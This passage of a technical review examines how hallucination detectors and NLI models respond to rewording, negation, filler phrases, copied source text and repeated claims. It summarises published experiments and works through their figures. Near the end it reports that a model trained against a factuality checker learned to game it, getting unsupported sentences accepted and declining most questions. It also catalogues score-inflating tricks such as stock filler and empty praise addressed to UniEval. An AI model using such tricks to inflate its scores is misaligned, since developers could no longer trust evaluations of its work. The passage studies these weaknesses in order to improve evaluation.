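Systems built on large language models still have trouble with names. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) examines systems that compare a fact with passages from other articles. All of them frequently confused different entities with the same name and reported contradictions that didn't exist. Translated names could also cause errors, as with the album title "DoriMusu 1" and its English form "Dreams 1". Their task is harder than checking a claim against one source,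 which is less likely to mention two people with the same name.

Aliases also affect what language models can recall. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different forms of a name. Abbreviations such as "NYT" for "The New York Times" often led to a different answer. A detector needs to recall less because it is given the source, but if the source uses only one form of a name, the detector still has to recognise that the other form refers to the same entity. Aliases for obscure people and organisations are probably the hardest, since they appear least often in training data.

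Other recent work on entities addresses different questions. *HalluEntity* (2025) labels hallucinations entity by entity, but uses the labels to test scores based on a model's own uncertainty rather than on a source document. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tests whether language models can tell that two database records describe the same thing. One of its tests hides the names to measure how much the judges rely on recognising them. The same edit would work for hallucination detectors. If a program replaces each name with the same placeholder in both source and claim, the source supports the claim as much as before, so any change in the score comes from the names.

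## Rewording that keeps the meaning

Godbole and Jia compared different claims, so the bias they found against heavy paraphrasing may partly reflect how hard the claims were to check. Comparing two wordings of the same claim largely avoids this problem, because the source and the facts stay the same. If the new wording keeps the meaning, any change in the score must come from the wording. Language models write most of the new versions in these experiments, and they don't always keep the meaning, especially when they add negations.

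### Conflicting verdicts from NLI models

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six NLI models trained on MNLI, including RoBERTa, BART and three sizes of a newer model called DeBERTa. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the examples that the model labels correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count.
2. Have Flan-T5-XL, a language model, rephrase the hypothesis.
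3. Accept a rephrasing only if, according to the NLI model under test, the old and new hypotheses entail each other. Repeat until there are five.
4. Put each of the five in place of the original hypothesis, and count the example as changed if at least one of them gets a different label.

In one example, the premise is that there were beads of perspiration on a man's brow. It entails "Sweat built up upon his face", and therefore also "The sweat had built up on his face."

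The third step means that a changed label is inconsistent with the model's other predictions. If a premise entails one sentence, and that sentence entails another, then the premise entails the second sentence too. A model that predicts the first two entailments but not the last is therefore wrong about at least one of the three.

The table shows averages over the six models. The last two columns cover only examples whose correct label is entailment, the label that matters for hallucination detection.

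| Dataset | Accuracy on the original wording | Label changed | Entailment lost | Entailment became contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87–91% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| SNLI | 84–89% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 35–53% | 41.3% | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 27–35% | 48.5% | 46.3% | 20.8% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 27–39% | 48.2% | 52.0% | 11.7% |

The average across SNLI and ANLI, which the models had not seen in training, is 23.7%. The ANLI results raise this average and are hard to interpret. Guessing among three labels gets about a third of the examples right, and several models did little better or even worse. Many of their correct answers must have been lucky, and such answers can easily change with the wording. The 16.5% for SNLI is a better estimate for a competent model on unfamiliar text.

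Arakelyan and colleagues also report that more than half of the changed labels switched to the opposite one. However, neutral has no opposite, so they counted every change from neutral as a switch. When MNLI examples lost their entailment label, only about a fifth changed to contradiction. An NLI-based detector would reject the claim whether the new label was neutral or contradiction, since only entailment counts as support.

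An example counts as a failure in the table if any of its five rewordings changes the label, so the failure rate for a single rewording is lower than the table's figures. On MNLI, that rate must be between 2.6%, if only one of the five rewordings fails each time, and 12.9%, if all five fail together.

Some of these failures may be due to rewordings that changed the meaning. Two annotators judged 99 of 100 sampled rewordings equivalent to the original, but with five rewordings per example, even a 1% rate of faulty ones could affect almost 5% of examples. On the other hand, the filter in step 3 excludes rewordings that the NLI model doesn't classify as equivalent, and the model would probably fail most often on those.

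Larger models were only slightly more consistent. On MNLI, labels changed for 13.8% of examples with the smallest DeBERTa and 11.5% with the two larger ones. Compressing a model reduced consistency by a larger amount. DistilBART, a smaller model trained to imitate BART, was only about three percentage points less accurate on MNLI and SNLI, but its labels changed for 16.8% of MNLI examples and 23.7% of SNLI examples, compared with 12.4% and 15.5% for BART. Developers who shrink a detector should therefore test its consistency as well as its accuracy.

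### Changes that accuracy hides

Accuracy may barely change if rewording makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) shows this with 1,126 pairs of original and reworded examples, each labelled entailed or not entailed. RoBERTa's accuracy was 83.8% on the original examples and 82.6% on the reworded ones, yet it changed its prediction on 8.0% of the pairs.

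RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its correct predictions (4.6% of all examples) and 20.9% of its wrong ones (3.4% of all examples). In total, 8.0% of its predictions changed, but accuracy reflects only the difference between the two groups, which is 1.2 points.

A more accurate model is not always more consistent. GPT-3 was almost nine points more accurate than BERT, but it changed its prediction on 10.1% of the examples, compared with 9.5% for BERT. Predictions changed more often when both the premise and the hypothesis were reworded.

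Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, propose a measure that separates the two properties. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that a model gets right, then the chance that it gets two random wordings both right or both wrong is

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²]

where E is the average over all problems. Take a model with an accuracy of 80%. If it gets four problems in five right in every wording and the fifth wrong in every wording, P_C is 1. If it gets every problem right in 80% of its wordings, P_C is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In the first case none of its errors depend on wording, and in the second case all of them probably do.

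The same approach gives the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording and not from the problem itself:

(1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A))

where A is the accuracy. With the figures from Verma and colleagues, this is roughly 0.080/0.280 for RoBERTa, or 29%. For BERT it is about 24%, and for GPT-3 about 32%. These are estimates, since there is only one rewording for each example, but they suggest that a substantial minority of errors might disappear in another wording.

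Detector benchmarks can also hide changes in verdicts caused by rewording. In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to give paraphrases similar scores. They report a higher F1 on LLM-AggreFact, but F1 doesn't measure how often the detector's verdicts still change under rewording.

### How a rewording can change support

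Machine-written paraphrases need checking. Verma and colleagues generated theirs with a fine-tuned version of T5 and discarded those that were too similar to the original. Crowd workers accepted only 1,350 of the remaining 2,449 as grammatical and similar in meaning. The researchers then removed 4% of the resulting examples by hand, because a small shift in meaning could have changed the correct label. Newer language models paraphrase much better, so one would expect a figure closer to the 99% that Arakelyan and colleagues report. But Arakelyan and colleagues had already filtered the paraphrases with their NLI model, so the 99% doesn't describe a language model's unfiltered output.

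People make such mistakes too. In one example from Srikanth and colleagues, crowd workers had to reword "You are too lazy to get out of bed" as a consideration in deciding whether it is okay to cancel a job interview. One rejected version says that you are feeling sick and can't make yourself get up. The scene is similar, but the rewording replaces a poor excuse, laziness, with a good one, illness.

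Replacing words with synonyms can also change a claim's meaning. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, left synonym swaps out of their tests of factuality metrics because they can introduce errors and make the correct label ambiguous. For example, a source that says a man was convicted of manslaughter supports the claim that he was convicted of a killing. Replacing "killing" with "murder" makes the claim false, even though a thesaurus may list the two words together. Legal and medical texts contain many terms that are close in meaning but not interchangeable.

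If the source supports a claim, it also supports any rewording that follows from that claim, even one that leaves out details. For example, a source that supports "Phyllis Schlafly has died in Missouri, aged 92" also supports "Phyllis Schlafly has died in Missouri". But if the source doesn't support the claim, dropping details can remove the error. If the claim gave her age as 87, the shorter version would be a factual correction, and a good detector should score it higher. Simplifying a text is therefore a fair test of stability only if the original text was correct.

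Some detectors penalise claims for leaving out details, even when the claims are correct. Chen, Liu and Qiu examined 140 errors made by FactCC. The most common cause, at 31.4%, was that the claim omitted details from the article. In one case, the article introduced Phil Rudd as the drummer of AC/DC, and FactCC rejected a claim that called him only "Rudd". More complex paraphrasing, such as merging sentences or switching between active and passive, accounted for 11.8% of the errors. FactCC is an old detector, but simplification is a common edit in tests of newer ones and could lower their scores for the same reason.

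### Factual corrections compared with rewordings

Changed labels show that NLI models respond to wording, but they don't show whether rewording affects a detector's final score much compared with a real error. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* compares the two effects. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries from GenAudit and measured how much each detector's score changed when human annotators corrected the facts. They then had a GPT model make edits that should preserve the meaning: paraphrasing, simplifying, replacing words with synonyms, reordering the text and restating sentences with negations. They also tested added text, such as sentences copied from the source.

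The corrections come from *GenAudit* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). Eight language models summarised 90 documents (BBC articles, transcripts of doctor's appointments and Reddit posts). A fact-checking model suggested edits, which annotators accepted or rejected. The annotators then looked for errors the model had missed and fixed them with as few changes as possible. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong, with rates from 1.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 21.8% for Falcon-7B.

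A typical correction thus affects few words, while a paraphrase can affect every sentence. This matters for detectors that average scores over sentences. Suppose a summary has ten sentences, one of them false, and a correction raises that sentence's score from 0.10 to 0.90. The average rises by 0.08. If a paraphrase then lowers every sentence's score by 0.08, the average returns to where it started, and a developer who made both changes at once would see no improvement.

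Even a detector that only counted words shared with the source could respond to corrections, since the right name or number usually appears in the source and the wrong one often doesn't. A rise in score after a correction is therefore evidence of understanding only if rewording changes the score much less.

QuestEval's scores barely change when errors are corrected, so it isn't useful for checking whether a new version of a summariser makes fewer errors of this kind, no matter how stable its scores are under rewording.

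The ChatGPT judge came closest to the desired pattern. Ramprasad and Wallace found it somewhat sensitive to negation but relatively robust overall, and it consistently distinguished real corrections from irrelevant changes. MiniCheck and UniEval were highly sensitive to negations that were supposed to preserve the meaning. This is surprising for MiniCheck, which depended less on surface features than QuestEval did in the same researchers' test with easy, medium and hard summaries. However, that test used summaries as models had written them, which probably contain few of the contrived negations that a rewriting prompt produces.

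The corrected summaries may still contain errors. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in news summaries and gave people three minutes to check each one. These people found 62% of the wrong words without help and 79% with the fact-checking model's suggestions. The annotators who wrote the corrections worked under different conditions, so they may have found a larger share. Any error they missed would be in the summary before and after correction, so it would lower both scores without necessarily changing the difference between them.

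The rewordings are a bigger source of doubt. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that the GPT model may have introduced inconsistencies, but they believe such cases are rare. This is plausible for ordinary paraphrases but less certain for negation, where two of the detectors reacted most strongly.

### Longer documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein applied the same approach to long texts in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. They tested six detectors on summaries of legal, fictional and scientific texts. They edited each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its factual consistency, including paraphrasing, negation and inserting source text. Some detectors were highly sensitive to these changes in form, while others were more stable.

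Averaging sentence scores over a long summary shrinks the random effects of rewording but not the consistent ones. Suppose rewording changes each sentence's score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.20. In a summary of 25 sentences, the change in the average score has a standard deviation of only 0.20/√25 = 0.04. A detector could therefore look stable on the whole summary but be erratic on single sentences, which matters if it is used to highlight errors for a reader. If rewording instead lowers every sentence's score by 0.10, the average also falls by 0.10, no matter how long the summary is. A clear fall in the average score of a long summary thus points to a consistent bias against the new wording.

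Chunking may also cause part of a detector's sensitivity to rewording on long documents. If a paraphrase merges two sentences whose evidence lies in different chunks, the score can fall even if the model handles the new wording correctly. Running the same detector with and without chunking, as Godbole and Jia did, would show how much chunking contributes.

### Does a negated sentence still mean the same?

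One way to restate a sentence is to negate its opposite, so that "the motion failed" becomes "the motion did not pass". If detectors score the second version much lower, they may be responding to the word "not" itself.

Gururangan and colleagues found that crowd workers often used negation to write contradictions for NLI datasets, and models trained on those datasets can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) sorted samples of NLI models' errors by probable cause. It attributed 13% of them to strong negation words such as "no" or "not", which led the model to predict contradiction when the hypothesis was neutral or entailed. UniEval's training could have a similar effect, because its inconsistent examples include sentences that a program altered by swapping in antonyms.

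Double negatives are particularly difficult for NLI models. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tests these models on negation that affects only part of a clause. Even the best model, a RoBERTa trained on MNLI and additional examples of negation, got 42.3% of the examples wrong that combined "not" with a word that has a negative prefix or suffix, as in "not unusual". Language models often produce such phrases when they have to negate a sentence while keeping its meaning.

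But the low scores could also be partly correct. Many English opposites have a middle ground between them, so denying one doesn't assert the other. The hand-written examples in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), a study of what drives an NLI model's decisions, show how easily the meaning shifts.

| Original | Version with a negation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The street is crowded. | The street is not empty. | Two people are enough to make the second true. |
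| A man is moving on the water. | A man is not sitting still on the water. | He could be standing still. |
| A man and a woman are touching each other. | A man and a woman are not far away from each other. | They could be a metre apart. |

These versions kept the NLI label the same, as intended. All three are weaker than the originals, so a source that supports the original also supports the new version. A detector that gives the new version a lower score in that case is making a mistake, even though the two versions aren't equivalent.

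The score should fall only if the new version says something that the source doesn't support. A rewriter may drop one of the two negatives, so that "profits rose" becomes "profits did not rise" instead of "profits did not fall". It may also negate the wrong part of the sentence, turning "not all members voted for the bill" into the much stronger claim "no members voted for the bill". Or it may overstate the source, as when "the drug helped most patients" becomes "the drug did not fail to help any patient".

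A few such mistakes would have a noticeable effect on the average. Suppose a perfect detector gives 0.90 to supported sentences and 0.10 to unsupported ones, and that a share q of the negated sentences is now wrong. The average score is then

0.90 − 0.80·q

If a quarter of the rewritten sentences changed the meaning by mistake, the average score falls from 0.90 to 0.70, even though the detector has no bias against negation. A fall of 0.50 would require more than 60% to be wrong. Readers therefore cannot interpret the size of a fall without knowing how many of the rewritten sentences kept their meaning.

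An NLI model is a poor tool for checking whether a reworded sentence keeps its meaning in these experiments. If it labels a negated sentence as contradicting the original, the meaning may have changed, or the model may have made the very error that the experiment is meant to detect. A filter like the one Arakelyan and colleagues used removes the sentences that the NLI model misclassifies along with those that are really wrong, so detectors with similar weaknesses look more robust than they are.

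A rewriter can spread a single fact over two sentences, which also complicates checking one sentence at a time. For example, "Everyone but the mayor voted yes" might become "The mayor did not vote yes. Everyone else did." Together the new sentences keep the meaning, but the second can't be understood without the first. A sentence-level check could therefore wrongly report a change in meaning, and a detector that scores each sentence separately could give a lower score because of the split rather than the negation.

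Language models' difficulties with negation are a further reason for caution. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer in 52% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them. Rewriting a sentence is a different task, and models may well be better at it. But the GPT models used in earlier rewriting experiments were older and less capable than the ones tested here.

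Given the evidence from NLI models, detectors trained on similar data probably penalise negation unfairly to some extent. It is unclear how much of the sensitivity of MiniCheck and UniEval this explains. To find out, people would have to read the negated sentences, select those that kept their meaning, and compare their scores with those of the originals. Until then, results for ordinary paraphrases are better evidence of how a detector handles rewording, because a language model is less likely to reverse the meaning when it doesn't have to add a negation.

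### Rewording and newer LLM judges

Like the ChatGPT judge, newer models have been relatively stable in tests. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summarising the logs of computer incidents, uses GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. To test them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 reword all 90 reference summaries, changing the words and internal structure as much as possible. They also had a language model write versions that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. Both judges gave the reworded summaries nearly the highest possible scores and strongly penalised the ones with a different meaning.

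This is the right pattern, and the edits that changed the meaning show that the judges don't simply approve everything. However, the rewording was milder than it sounds. The average word overlap was 0.56 (shared words divided by all distinct words across both texts), so two versions with equally large vocabularies share about 72% of their words. The overlap probably stayed so high because incident reports contain many service names, error codes and times that a rewriter can't change.

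The judges also had an easier task than a hallucination detector. They compared each reworded summary with the original summary, which has the same content and a similar length. A detector must find the evidence in a much longer source, and the wording of the claim may affect whether it succeeds. The researchers checked only ten rewordings by hand. Still, serious changes in meaning were probably uncommon, since the judges scored nearly all the rewordings highly.

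## Filler phrases and copied source sentences

A writer can also change a text without rewording its sentences, by adding a filler phrase that contains no information about the source's subject or a sentence copied from the source. Neither addition corrects an existing error, so a detector should still flag any error it should have flagged before. In practice, either addition can raise the detector's score about as much as correcting the error would.

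### Looking for phrases that detectors favour

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for filler phrases in the 20% of summaries that each detector scored highest. They ranked the word pairs in these summaries by TF-IDF, a weight that is high for terms that are frequent in some texts but rare across the collection. The highest-ranked pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into "the document discusses". They also used a sentence asserting that the summary is consistent with its source. They scored each phrase as if it were a whole summary, then appended it to real summaries.

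The ranking alone is weak evidence, because models that write "the document discusses" may make fewer errors. Appending the phrase to an existing summary avoids this problem because the rest of the text stays the same.

A strict checker should treat the two phrases differently. "The document discusses" is a fragment that is trivially true of almost any document. The assertion of consistency is a factual claim that the source can't support, because a news article doesn't mention its own summary. The assertion is also false if the summary contains an error.

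Four detectors (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) scored filler phrases alone more than 0.2 higher than real summaries. Appending a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did and often more than using a better summarising model. A weak summariser that ended every summary with a stock sentence could therefore outrank a stronger one. The ChatGPT judge's scores changed little, although LLM judges have other weaknesses, such as relying on their own knowledge. These results come from the first version of Ramprasad and Wallace's paper, from November 2024. They revised it as late as November 2025, so the current figures may differ.

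### How much of the gain comes from averaging

When sentence scores are averaged, adding a sentence that scores above the current average raises the overall score, as the dilution formula showed. The paper includes a few examples that can be used to check whether this effect is enough to explain the gains. In the table, the plain mean is the midpoint between the summary's score and the phrase's score.

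| Detector | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Plain mean | Score of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The paper doesn't report the plain means, which are calculated from its printed scores. The examples were selected, so they show what can happen but not how often.

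For MiniCheck and UniEval, averaging fully explains the increase. The models wrongly give a phrase without content a score near 1, and that score then counts for half of the text's mean. The increase is especially large for MiniCheck because, as *MiniCheck* notes, most checkers return scores near the extremes. If a one-sentence summary scores close to 0 and the filler close to 1, the average is about 0.5, however serious the summary's error was.

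Adding the filler phrase raised the AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores by more than averaging can explain. If the phrase kept its own score, the original summary would need to score 0.59 instead of 0.33 on AlignScore, and 0.71 instead of 0.26 on SummaC-Conv, to produce the combined score. Both detectors score each sentence separately, so adding a sentence should not change the other sentences' scores. The discrepancy would be larger for a longer summary, because the phrase would have less weight in the average.

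The program may have failed to separate the phrase from the sentence before it, for instance because of missing punctuation, so that the model scored the two as a single claim. The SummaC example from Laban and colleagues scored 0.67 when sentence scores were averaged but 0.91 when both texts were scored whole. Joining an unsupported sentence to supported ones can evidently hide it better than averaging does. However, the source was also whole in that case, so the comparison isn't exact, and the cause of the extra gain is still unknown.

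The reported average gains of 0.10 to 0.15 also do not settle whether averaging alone raised the scores. Adding one sentence that scores 0.2 higher than a one-sentence summary raises the mean by 0.10. For a three-sentence summary, the added sentence must score 0.40 higher to produce the same rise. Averaging alone could explain the reported gains only if the summaries were very short or the added phrases scored well over 0.2 higher.

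### Telling UniEval that the summary is good

If filler raises a score, the cause could be its wording or the lack of anything to check. Control phrases can help distinguish the two, and Ramprasad and Wallace included neutral and hedging ones. Earlier, in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced human-written summaries of 100 news articles with short texts that praise a summary without containing one, and reported UniEval's scores for several variants. Each text began with "Answer:", as if replying to UniEval's question.

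| Text | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| Human-written summary of the article | 0.859 |
| "Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary." | 0.885 |
| The same, followed by "And yes, it is relevant." | 0.857 |
| "Yes" four times | 0.796 |
| "Yes, this is a really good summary." | 0.756 |
| A statement that the summary is not coherent, consistent or relevant | 0.611 |
| Human-written summary of a different article | 0.044 |
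| The third text, followed by a summary of a different article | 0.348 |

UniEval gave empty praise about the same score for consistency with the article as it gave a human summary. He et al. count a metric as failing their test only if the worthless text scores at least as high as the real one. By that rule, UniEval's consistency score fails with the second text and passes with the third by only 0.002.

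The researchers found this surprising, since UniEval wasn't trained to follow instructions. They suggest that language models tend to produce output that fits the context, which here already contains the answer "Yes". Changing the praise to criticism lowered the score from 0.857 to 0.611, so the wording matters. But the criticism still scored far above the summary of a different article, so most of the effect doesn't depend on praise.

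UniEval's training may explain this. Zhong and colleagues made its inconsistent examples from real summaries, each with a specific error. They included no text that contained no claims about the article, so UniEval may treat any text without a visible error as consistent.

The last row of the table tests averaging better than the single UniEval example above because it covers a whole set of summaries. The praise has two sentences, and the human summaries typically have three. A plain mean over five sentences would be (2 × 0.857 + 3 × 0.044)/5, or 0.37, close to the actual 0.348. Filler therefore seems to raise UniEval's scores almost entirely because empty sentences score high and are included in the average.

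### Filler can also lower a score

Some detectors make the opposite mistake. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* added "and true is true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. This filler cannot change the meaning, since a premise that entails a hypothesis also entails that hypothesis joined to a statement that is always true. The paper therefore kept the original labels.

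Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis cut the accuracy of the best of six models from 74.2% to 47.2%. Adding "and false is not true", which also introduces a negation, cut it to 39.5%. Adding "and true is true" five times to the premise instead, which resembles padding the source, cut it to 48.2%. The other five models also lost accuracy in all three tests. Averaging can't explain these drops, since the filler was part of the sentence and the model gave one verdict on the whole. The tests show that filler inside a sentence can directly reduce an NLI model's accuracy, but these models predate BERT, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current detectors.

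*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested RAGAS on answers to questions that the supplied documents only partly covered. RAGAS uses a language model, here Claude Haiku 4.5, to check an answer against its context. It found at least one unsupported claim in each of the 20 hand-labelled answers, including the five that the human labeller considered clean. It counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the context and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. With only 20 answers and one labeller, the error rate is very uncertain, but the reason for the errors is fairly clear.

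*When the Knowledge Runs Out* doesn't treat this as a flaw in RAGAS, since the metric measures whether an answer stays within its context. But the effect is perverse for a system that should admit when its documents lack an answer, because each honest admission lowers its score.

A detector can count a sentence that makes no claim about the subject as supported, count it as unsupported, or leave it out of the calculation. Counting it as supported rewards padding, and counting it as unsupported penalises courtesies and admissions of ignorance. Leaving it out avoids both problems, but requires the detector to recognise such sentences.

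### Adding sentences from the source

Copied source sentences are a harder case than filler because they make claims that the source supports. Ramprasad and Wallace added source sentences to summaries with factual errors. This often raised the summaries' scores at least as much as correcting the errors did, even when the added sentence was unrelated to the error.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* used GPT-4o to insert source text into summaries, then used an NLI model to check whether the new summaries contradicted the old ones. They rarely did. This is reassuring about GPT-4o's editing, but it doesn't test whether the original summaries were accurate. If an original summary had given a wrong date, inserting the source's sentence with the right date should produce a contradiction.

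One inserted sentence should matter much less in a long summary than in a short one. If 25 sentences average 0.70, adding a copied sentence that scores 0.98 raises the mean only to 0.71. A large change after a single insertion would therefore suggest a cause other than averaging, such as the way the detector splits the text.

He and colleagues submitted the entire source article as its own summary. Its UniEval consistency score was 0.946, compared with 0.859 for human-written summaries. As they acknowledge, the copy is strictly speaking consistent. They object to the rise in UniEval's overall score, because the copy does not summarise anything. That score, the average of the scores for four qualities, rose from 0.864 to 0.920. The relevance score also rose, from 0.781 to 0.869, although Zhong and colleagues define relevance as containing only the important information in the source.

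Copying also pays when a model does it throughout an answer. Pham and colleagues write the share of supported sentences as

R = sₐ + ρ(s_c − sₐ)

where sₐ is the share of the model's own sentences that the source supports, s_c is the same share for copied sentences, and ρ is the proportion of sentences that are copied. By the human labels mentioned earlier, sₐ is 87.8% and s_c is 98.1%. Raising ρ from 40% to 70% would then lift R from 91.9% to 95.0%, without making a single self-written sentence more reliable. In their samples, answers that copied more did earn a higher reward than other answers to the same question, for every model and dataset.

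### Is the higher score a mistake?

Adding a sentence copied from the source raises a text's factual precision, the share of its claims that the source supports. If a detector is meant to measure factual precision, its score should rise too. But if a summary of a doctor's appointment gives the wrong dose, adding a correct sentence about the patient's next visit makes the summary more accurate on average but no safer.

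Even when a detector measures factual precision perfectly, the metric also rewards a system for saying little, because a text with few claims has few chances to be wrong. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) makes this point and tests it on Formula 1 and weather data, where researchers can list all the relevant facts. The ranking of the models reversed once the score also required coverage of those facts.

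But the defence based on factual precision explains only part of the effect of copying. Suppose a summary has m sentences, one of them false, and a detector gives every supported sentence a score of b and every unsupported one a score of a. Correcting the false sentence raises the mean by

(b − a) / m

while adding one copied sentence, which also scores b, raises it by

(b − a) / (m(m + 1))

The correction should therefore raise the mean m + 1 times as much as adding the copied sentence does. For a three-sentence summary with b = 0.9 and a = 0.1, the mean starts at 0.63. The correction raises it to 0.90, while the copied sentence raises it only to 0.70.

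Ramprasad and Wallace often found that adding source sentences raised scores about as much as correcting errors did, or more. Corrections should raise scores more, but adding several sentences at once or leaving some errors uncorrected would narrow the gap. Otherwise, the detector either responds too weakly to corrections or scores supported sentences in the model's own words lower than copied ones. The second possibility fits the bias against paraphrase that Godbole and Jia found. Either would be a mistake, even if users only want to know the share of supported text.

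The same comparison applies to filler, but the defence is even weaker. A sentence that makes no claim about the subject adds no supported information, and a sentence saying that a faulty summary is consistent adds a false claim.

### Are such texts a fair test?

An obvious objection is that detectors were built for ordinary summaries. Nobody submits "the document discusses" as a summary, and UniEval's training data contain no texts that begin by answering its question. Machine-learning models often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, so odd scores on such texts may be weak evidence of how accurate the detectors are on normal summaries.

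This objection is reasonable for the phrases scored on their own. It is less convincing for the appended phrases, because Ramprasad and Wallace derived "the document discusses" from summaries that the detectors had rated highly. The words are therefore ordinary, although their position at the end of a finished summary is unusual. Copied source sentences are even more ordinary, since many summarisers produce them.

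Unusual wording also needn't make a text hard to judge. In the study that added "and true is true" to hypotheses, three annotators labelled a sample of the results, and their labels agreed with the original ones 91% of the time. With the phrase repeated five times in the premise, agreement was 85%. The annotators evidently recognised that the additions were irrelevant, so unclear examples can't explain the NLI models' failures.

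The objection also assumes that the texts given to a detector will stay similar to its training data. That assumption fails when someone has a reason to raise the score. He and colleagues warn that their texts could be used to cheat in a competition, and a model can learn similar tricks without anyone intending it. When Pham and colleagues added a penalty for copying to their reward, the trained model learned other ways to get the checker to accept its sentences. The checker accepted 67.4% of the model's sentences when given the question without the source, up from 21.5%, and the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1%.

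How much the objection matters therefore depends on how the detector is used. Stock phrases may be rare enough to ignore when a newsroom checks summaries from a model that wasn't trained against the detector. But if a developer uses the detector as a training reward, the model may start to routinely produce text that looks artificial today.

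## Repetition and trivially true claims

Repeating a true statement, or adding one that is true of almost anyone, can raise a score in much the same way as copying sentences from the source, but unlike copying, it gives the reader no more information. The best evidence for this effect comes from metrics that split a text into separate claims and check each one.

### Factual precision

Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced factual precision as a way to grade biographies that language models had written. The method has two steps:

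1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain a single piece of information.
2. A checker decides for each fact whether a source, in their case Wikipedia, supports it.

The score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts. According to *MiniCheck*, FActScore's biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 facts, so each fact accounts for roughly 2 to 4 percentage points.

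*OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version of the metric, lists three assumptions behind it: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The last assumption doesn't require the facts in the text under test to differ from one another, so a text could raise its score by repeating a supported fact.

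Suppose a biography makes ten claims and the source supports five of them. Its factual precision is 50%. If the writer restates one of the supported claims ten times, the source supports 15 of 20 claims and the score rises to 75%, although all five false claims are still there. Reaching 90% would take 40 restatements. Restating a false claim ten times would instead lower the score to 25%, with 5 of 20 claims supported.

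A reader of the longer biography still learns only ten things, half of them wrong, although one could defend the 75% because three quarters of the statements in the text are true.

Repetition can raise a score even when no one intends it to. For example, an answer that ends with a recap states its main points twice. If those points are more often correct than the details, as seems likely, the recap will raise the answer's factual precision.

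### Repeats that come from the splitting step

The program that splits a text into facts can introduce repetition that the text doesn't contain. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won the Campeonato Paulista and the Copa do Brasil. The paper's program may extract one fact for each trophy and attach the club to both, which makes four units of information when the sentence contains only three.

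If one of the trophies were wrong, counting all four units would give 3/4, or 75%. TriQua counts the club only once, which gives 2/3, or 67%. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores agreed better with human scores than those of a version that counted the repeats. Nobody had padded these biographies to game the metric, so the result suggests that removing duplicates is useful even in ordinary text. It doesn't show how well TriQua would handle a claim restated in new words, which the program might extract as a different fact.

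The score also depends on how finely a program splits the text into claims. Liu and colleagues compare how several programs split a short text about France, which says that the country is in Europe and that it had 64.5 million people as of 2026, not counting overseas departments. RefChecker splits the text into four claims, each a simple triple of subject, relation and object. VeriScore produces two claims because it keeps details such as dates with the main statement. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 75% with RefChecker's claims and 50% with VeriScore's. Factual precision scores are therefore comparable only if the same program did the splitting.

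### Claims that are hard to get wrong

A model can also raise its factual precision by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. A biography might say that its subject was a person, was born, and had a career. Unlike filler phrases, these are real claims about the subject, and the checker is correct to accept them because the source supports them. But each one adds as much to the score as a claim about a date or a prize.

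Some of these claims are not full sentences. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of training methods meant to reduce errors, describes a generated biography of the singer Mindy Smith that includes a list of her songs. VeriScore extracted bare titles such as "One Moment More" as claims and labelled them supported. A title alone has no clear meaning as a claim, but a list of ten could add ten supported claims to the total.

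A model can also reduce its risk of error by making fewer claims. In the same comparison, the FAITH method had the highest factual precision when checked against Wikipedia, but its answers made very few claims. Min and colleagues were aware of this weakness and recommend reporting the score together with the average number of facts and the share of questions that the model declined to answer.

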